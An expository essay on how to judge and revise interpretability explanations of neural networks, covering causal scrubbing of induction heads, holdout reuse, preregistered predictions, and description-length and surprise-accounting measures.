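The question about intended use is part of a broader disagreement about how to judge explanations. Some researchers think we should judge an explanation only by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces what the network does. Others would rather consider whether it helps with a practical task.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that scientific explanation aims at truth, and that the properties worth valuing in an explanation are those that make it more likely to be true. They count practical usefulness among these properties because it suggests that an explanation works beyond the problem it was designed for. They mention tests of sparse autoencoder features on tasks such as making a network forget something and building robust classifiers. In their view, success at these tasks is evidence that an explanation is true, rather than a substitute for its truth.

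The argument for judging explanations by their usefulness starts from the fact that every explanation is partly wrong. Miller and Dunson accept that the idealised model behind an analysis may be a useful fiction, and say that a simple model can be more appropriate than a complicated one that fits better. Chan's team found that faithfulness scores are also hard to interpret, and the diffusion model of a language model's activations showed that maximising them can lead away from understanding. Buck Shlegeris came to prefer judging methods by their practical use out of this kind of frustration.

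But an explanation can be useful for the wrong reason. For example, a team might study the translation neuron that controls the masculine article, using data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. If they believe the neuron detects doctors, they might disable it to make "the doctor" feminine, and the edit would work on every sentence they have. If the neuron detects men instead, the same edit would produce the wrong article when the network translates a sentence about a male teacher.

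A true explanation can also be useless. A short program that looks for numbers between 1000 and 2100 would probably find years more reliably than the year unit. That would be a good reason not to use the unit to find years, but it wouldn't show that the explanation of the unit is wrong.

We therefore shouldn't judge whether an explanation is true by its practical success, although its intended use is the best guide to how much error to accept. A practical task is a good test of an explanation when success depends on the explanation being right. Before disabling the translation neuron, the team could predict how the edit would affect sentences about female doctors and male teachers. If the neuron detects doctors, disabling it should change the article only for the female doctors, and if it detects men, only for the male teachers.

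## Revising an explanation that has failed

The year explanation failed in two ways. The unit was active on 140 of 150 prices and street addresses, and in another test it missed half of the years before 1900. Suppose the researchers decide that both discrepancies matter. They have four options:

- Narrow the scope. They could claim only that the unit detects years from 1900 onwards.
- Add a mechanism. They could propose that a second unit detects early years and suppresses this one.
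- Change the variables. They could replace "is a year" with "is a four-digit number".
- Give the explanation up, and look for a different account of the unit.

Each of the first three revisions can remove a discrepancy from the data the researchers already have, so a better fit to that data is weak evidence for the revision. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a stricter standard. He called a series of revisions progressive if it predicts new facts and some of them turn out to be true, and degenerating if it only accounts for failures after they happen. Proposing the second unit would be progressive if the researchers then found it and disabling it made the first unit respond to 1850. Excluding early years from the explanation's scope would not meet this standard, because it predicts nothing new.

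Narrowing an explanation's scope can still be right, as long as the researchers report it. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, repeated 102 of its experiments on a second dataset. One finding, about line breaks, didn't carry over, so the paper limited that claim to the original dataset. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that researchers should set numerical pass marks before the analysis so that they can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

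### How a small model continues repeated text

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable. Redwood Research intended it for use while researchers are still developing an explanation, so that they can revise it, see how the score changes, and revise it again. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a series of these revisions for a model with two layers and eight attention heads per layer.

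The tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared and the text reaches "urs" again, "ley" is a good prediction. Researchers call the heads that make such predictions induction heads, and this model seems to have two, both in the second layer.

An attention head compares a vector from the current token, the query, with a vector from each earlier token, the key. Where the two match, it copies a third vector, the value. The simple account of induction makes a claim about each:

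- Keys depend only on a head in the first layer that copies each token onto the next position. The first "ley" therefore carries a copy of "urs".
- Queries depend only on the current token, "urs", so they match the first "ley".
- Values depend only on the token at the matching position, so the head copies "ley" into the prediction.

The researchers tested the explanation on tokens after which repetition is especially informative. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they ran the induction heads on an unrelated text. They scored a loss of 0.213 as 0 per cent and a loss of 0.160 as 100 per cent. They tested each claim separately and then all three together.

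| Version of the explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Exempts four first-layer heads from scrubbing | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Drops the exemption, and treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
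| Adds a list of special tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the joint score is within two points of the product of the other three. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. The errors therefore roughly multiply, and the queries had the most room for improvement.

The 35 per cent didn't surprise the researchers. They had asked some of the people who first proposed the simple account to guess the score, and the guesses were roughly right.

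### Which revisions were discoveries

Including the average effect of the first-layer heads in the explanation added 27 points. These heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its vector in a predictable way that later heads can use. The revision also includes the claim that it doesn't matter how the heads' attention varies with context. To test this, the researchers used attention patterns from an unrelated text. The claim held up well for values, at 97 per cent, but less well for queries, at 76 per cent.

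Letting queries and keys use the last three tokens added 14 points. The idea was that the induction heads may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" do in the example. Researchers could test this new prediction by comparing repeated text in which both tokens match with text in which only "urs" does, but the post doesn't report such a comparison. The researchers also tried other sets of positions before settling on these three, so the 14 points are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

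Exempting four heads from scrubbing raised the score from 76 to 91 per cent, but only by withdrawing the explanation's claims about those heads. The researchers were unhappy with how unspecific this made the explanation.

Three of the heads turned out to attend mostly to copies of the current token, anywhere in the text. A first-layer head copies information only from token embeddings, which in this model don't include position, so attending to an earlier "urs" has the same effect as attending to the current one. Forcing the heads to attend only to the current token should therefore barely affect the queries. The queries scored 97 per cent with this restriction, compared with 98 when the heads were exempt. This is the clearest discovery in the series, although the joint score fell from 91 to 86 because the keys had lost their exemption too.

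The list of special tokens was another patch. The head that copies the previous token behaves differently around certain quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and on full stops and the word "to". The researchers used this list to sort positions into typical and atypical ones, and gained three points. They describe the result as clearly somewhat wrong, because it treats all atypical positions alike, although in some the head attends to the current token and in others to the token two back. The quotation marks on the list each take up two tokens, and the head sometimes skips over both. This may be a general rule for characters that the model splits into two tokens, in which case the head should also skip such characters when they aren't on the list.

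### Reusing held-out data

The researchers compared all six versions using the same pairing of texts, which made the comparisons more precise. They report no final test on fresh text. A rise from 35 to 86 per cent is probably too large to come from chance features of the data, but the three points from the list are less certain.

Data stops being held out once researchers use it to decide what to try next. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrate this with 20,000 examples, each made up of 10,000 random variables and given one of two labels chosen at random. A simulated analyst picked the variables that correlated best with the labels in one half of the data, then kept those whose correlations held up in the other half. A classifier built from 500 variables was right about 63 per cent of the time on both halves. On fresh data it was right 50 per cent of the time,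 the best any classifier could do.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a check on fresh data would mislead researchers with probability at most $\beta$. If they choose what to check after receiving $k$ bits of information about the data, then

$$P(\text{misled}) \le 2^k \beta.$$

Five pass-or-fail results carry five bits, so they multiply the bound on the chance of error by 32. Five scores to the nearest per cent have about ten billion possible combinations. With 100,000 independent tokens, the chance that a measured rate is wrong by more than one percentage point is at most about four in a billion, and multiplying this by ten billion gives a bound above 1, which is useless. With a million tokens, the bound after five scores is still negligible. Researchers who see only the scores can therefore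 avoid much of the problem by collecting more data. But a researcher who reads the examples on which the explanation failed learns far more than a few bits about them.

The simplest remedy is to hold out a final dataset that nobody looks at until the revisions are over. If the explanation fails on that dataset, the next revision needs a new one, which is expensive when creating it requires expert labels or separately trained networks.

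The reusable holdout lets them go back to the same data many times. In the version that Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout, the researchers can do whatever they like with the training data, but only a program can see the holdout:

1. The researchers submit a quantity between 0 and 1 for each example, such as whether the explanation made a wrong prediction.
2. The program compares its average on the training data with its average on the holdout.
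3. If the difference is below a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise, the program returns the training average.
4. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the year explanation's error rate is 5 per cent on the training data. If its error rate on the holdout is 6 per cent, the program will probably return 5 per cent, and the researchers learn only that they haven't overfitted by much. If the holdout rate is 15 per cent, they get a figure near 15 per cent and lose one unit of the budget. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. On the pure-noise data, this method gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

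The method works better for scoring explanations than for revising them the way researchers usually do. Redwood's researchers noticed the special tokens by examining how a head behaved on particular passages. A program that returns only averages would not have shown them any passages, so they would have had to take some from the training data.

Researchers also bias a test if they watch the score and stop when it looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check them. With this method, 102 runs were enough to show that a 13-head version of the indirect-object circuit recovered at least 90 per cent of the behaviour. Researchers can also test likely failures more often if they adjust the weight of the results. If they test one kind of swap three times as often as they originally specified, each result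 from that swap counts for a third as much. But the intervals assume that the researchers chose the explanation before the test. Someone who tests 20 explanations and reports the best still needs a correction such as Bonferroni's.

### Registering predictions in advance

Before they collect the data, researchers can also write down their predictions and pass marks, with a date that others can verify. This prevents them from presenting a revision as their original prediction, though it doesn't make an explanation more likely to be right.

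Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, did this for five language models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They studied mathematical solutions that a model writes correctly except for one plus or minus sign. From 1,000 cases, they identified the late layers that write the sign and a direction in the activations that represents it. They then committed to their predictions before testing them on 2,253 new cases. The explanations passed 23 of 29 checks, and the paper reports the six they failed.

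For integration problems, subtracting this direction corrected 13 of 14 held-out errors in which Llama-3.3-70B had wrongly written a minus. The same intervention corrected almost none of Phi-4's errors, even though Phi-4 also writes the sign in its late layers. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because about 15 of Phi-4's layers contribute to the sign and the wrong sign usually wins by a much larger margin. If they had been free to narrow the scope after seeing the results, they could have reported only the four models on which the intervention worked. Instead, they concluded that finding where a network makes a decision doesn't show that one can change the decision there. The intervention failed on only one model, so the redundancy explanation needs testing on others.

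Registered predictions can also reveal how little researchers understood. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) registered a range for the average score of six models on each of 12 tasks. All 12 averages came out above their registered ranges. The researchers had included capitalizing words as a control and predicted a score between 0 and 0.05, but it scored 0.473. Without the registered range, they could easily have described that result as another success.

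After a failure, researchers can revise their plan if they keep the original verdict. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) did this when its first main test failed. The researchers still counted that test as a failure under the original rules, and they set new criteria for the next experiments before those experiments had produced any data. Of the 14 original predictions, seven held, four failed and three had mixed results.

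*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) proposes a standard procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first register a prediction and test it blind on new networks. They then intervene on the proposed mechanism, with controls. Finally, they test whether the claim holds under different conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and feed their activations from each step into the next. The claim was about activation dimensions that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new networks, 97.8 per cent of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0 per cent of the actual cases. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet their registered thresholds. Editing the weights disrupted the proposed mechanism in all 393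 attempts. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

The 13 rejections show that the procedure can reject hypotheses, which many interpretability tests have not been shown to do. Survival alone is weaker evidence, because if all 15 hypotheses were false and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing, two or more would survive about 17 per cent of the time. The interventions make it much less likely that the two survivors here passed by chance.

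Bugaud's study provides limited evidence about large language models. It tested one mechanism in small networks of a different kind, and nobody can afford to train 300 new copies of a leading model. Most explanations of large models also concern a single network, so researchers would have to make blind predictions about new inputs or interventions rather than new networks. The study of sign errors shows that registering such predictions works, but Bugaud's success rates don't apply to them.

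### Charging for complexity

A revision usually makes an explanation longer, and a long enough explanation can fit anything. The principle of minimum description length puts a price on this. Like the measure that Gauderis and colleagues use, it adds the length of the explanation $E$ in bits to the bits still needed to describe the data $D$, and it prefers the explanation with the smallest total:

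$$L(E) + L(D \mid E), \qquad L(D \mid E) = -\log_2 P(D \mid E)$$

An outcome with a probability of one in eight costs three bits.

Of the 9,800 tokens that weren't years, 240 activated the unit. The researchers could describe all 9,800 with a single activation rate, add a list of the 140 prices and addresses that activated the unit, or give four-digit numbers their own rate. Suppose each rate takes about 7 bits to state, and picking out "four-digit numbers" from 1,000 possible categories takes 10 bits.

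| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the data | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rate for all tokens | 7 | 1,626 | 1,633 |
| One rate and a list of 140 exceptions | 1,061 | 803 | 1,864 |
| A separate rate for four-digit numbers | 23 | 856 | 879 |

The list fits the data best, but stating it takes more bits than it saves. The separate rate captures nearly the same pattern in 23 bits and also makes predictions about prices in other articles.

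However, a patch can shorten the total description if there is enough data. The list of special tokens in the induction study has about eight entries. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each entry takes about 15.6 bits to specify, for a total of about 125 bits. Three percentage points of the score correspond to a saving of about 0.0023 bits per prediction, so the list saves more bits than it adds after roughly 54,000 predictions. A description-length criterion therefore counts against patches that save few bits, but researchers still need to look for new predictions.

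In 2024, Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center described a related method, surprise accounting, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The method adds the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many things in it had to work out for no apparent reason, to the surprise that remains after the explanation.

Hilton's example is a circuit of logic gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true". There are 256 possible inputs, so with no explanation the remaining surprise is 256 bits. Hilton then improves the explanation in three steps:

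| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, which gives "true" three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

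Together, the three observations show that one half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, so for any input one of the two halves is true. The pattern of NOT gates saved less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the complete explanation depends on it. A researcher who judged each revision by its immediate gain might have dropped it, which is a good reason to judge the whole series of revisions, as Lakatos proposed.

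Description length, applied only to the circuit's outputs, would favour the rule "always true", which is very short but doesn't explain why this particular circuit follows it. Surprise accounting is meant to measure explanations of why it does. Its weakness is that the bit counts depend on what one considers possible. Noticing the OR gate adds one bit only if every gate had to be either AND or OR, and there is no agreed way to choose the possibilities for a neural network.

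So far, the method has worked only on tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies it to a network with ten parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts. The explanation has a total surprise of 40 bits, of which 14 come from checking the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 from comparing coefficients in four regions, and 22 from two pairs of coefficients being almost equal. ARC considers an explanation complete if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimization that went into the network, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard. ARC had not managed to explain a similar network with 432 parameters.

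### What to report

In 2026, Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers that made causal claims, and none had a section on the assumptions those claims required. A score can be meaningless without such details. Asiaee tested a simplified image classifier by swapping some of its activations. It agreed with the original network 99 per cent of the time when each activation had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

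A report on the year unit could include the following.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | Activations on English news articles, without interventions |
| Predictive form | Active with probability 0.95 on four-digit numbers and 0.01 on other tokens, independently |
| Data split | Separate articles for finding the unit, revising the explanation and the final test, with the number of times the researchers used each set |
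| Statistics | Activation rates for years before and after 1900, other four-digit numbers and all remaining tokens, and the number of misses per article |
| Margins set in advance | A rate of at most 1.3 per cent on the remaining tokens, because a higher rate would produce too many false hits in a search |
| Comparisons | The same search on randomized networks, and the rival explanation that the unit detects only years |
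| Failures | Silent on 10 of 20 years before 1900 |
| Revisions | Changed "year" to "four-digit number" after the first test, then tested the new version on unused articles |

The list of failures should include tests that turned out to be invalid. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) marks some of its registered predictions as unscoreable because a measurement or intervention was invalid, and counts them as neither passes nor failures. The list of revisions should include abandoned versions, because a reader needs to know how many attempts the researchers made before the final explanation.
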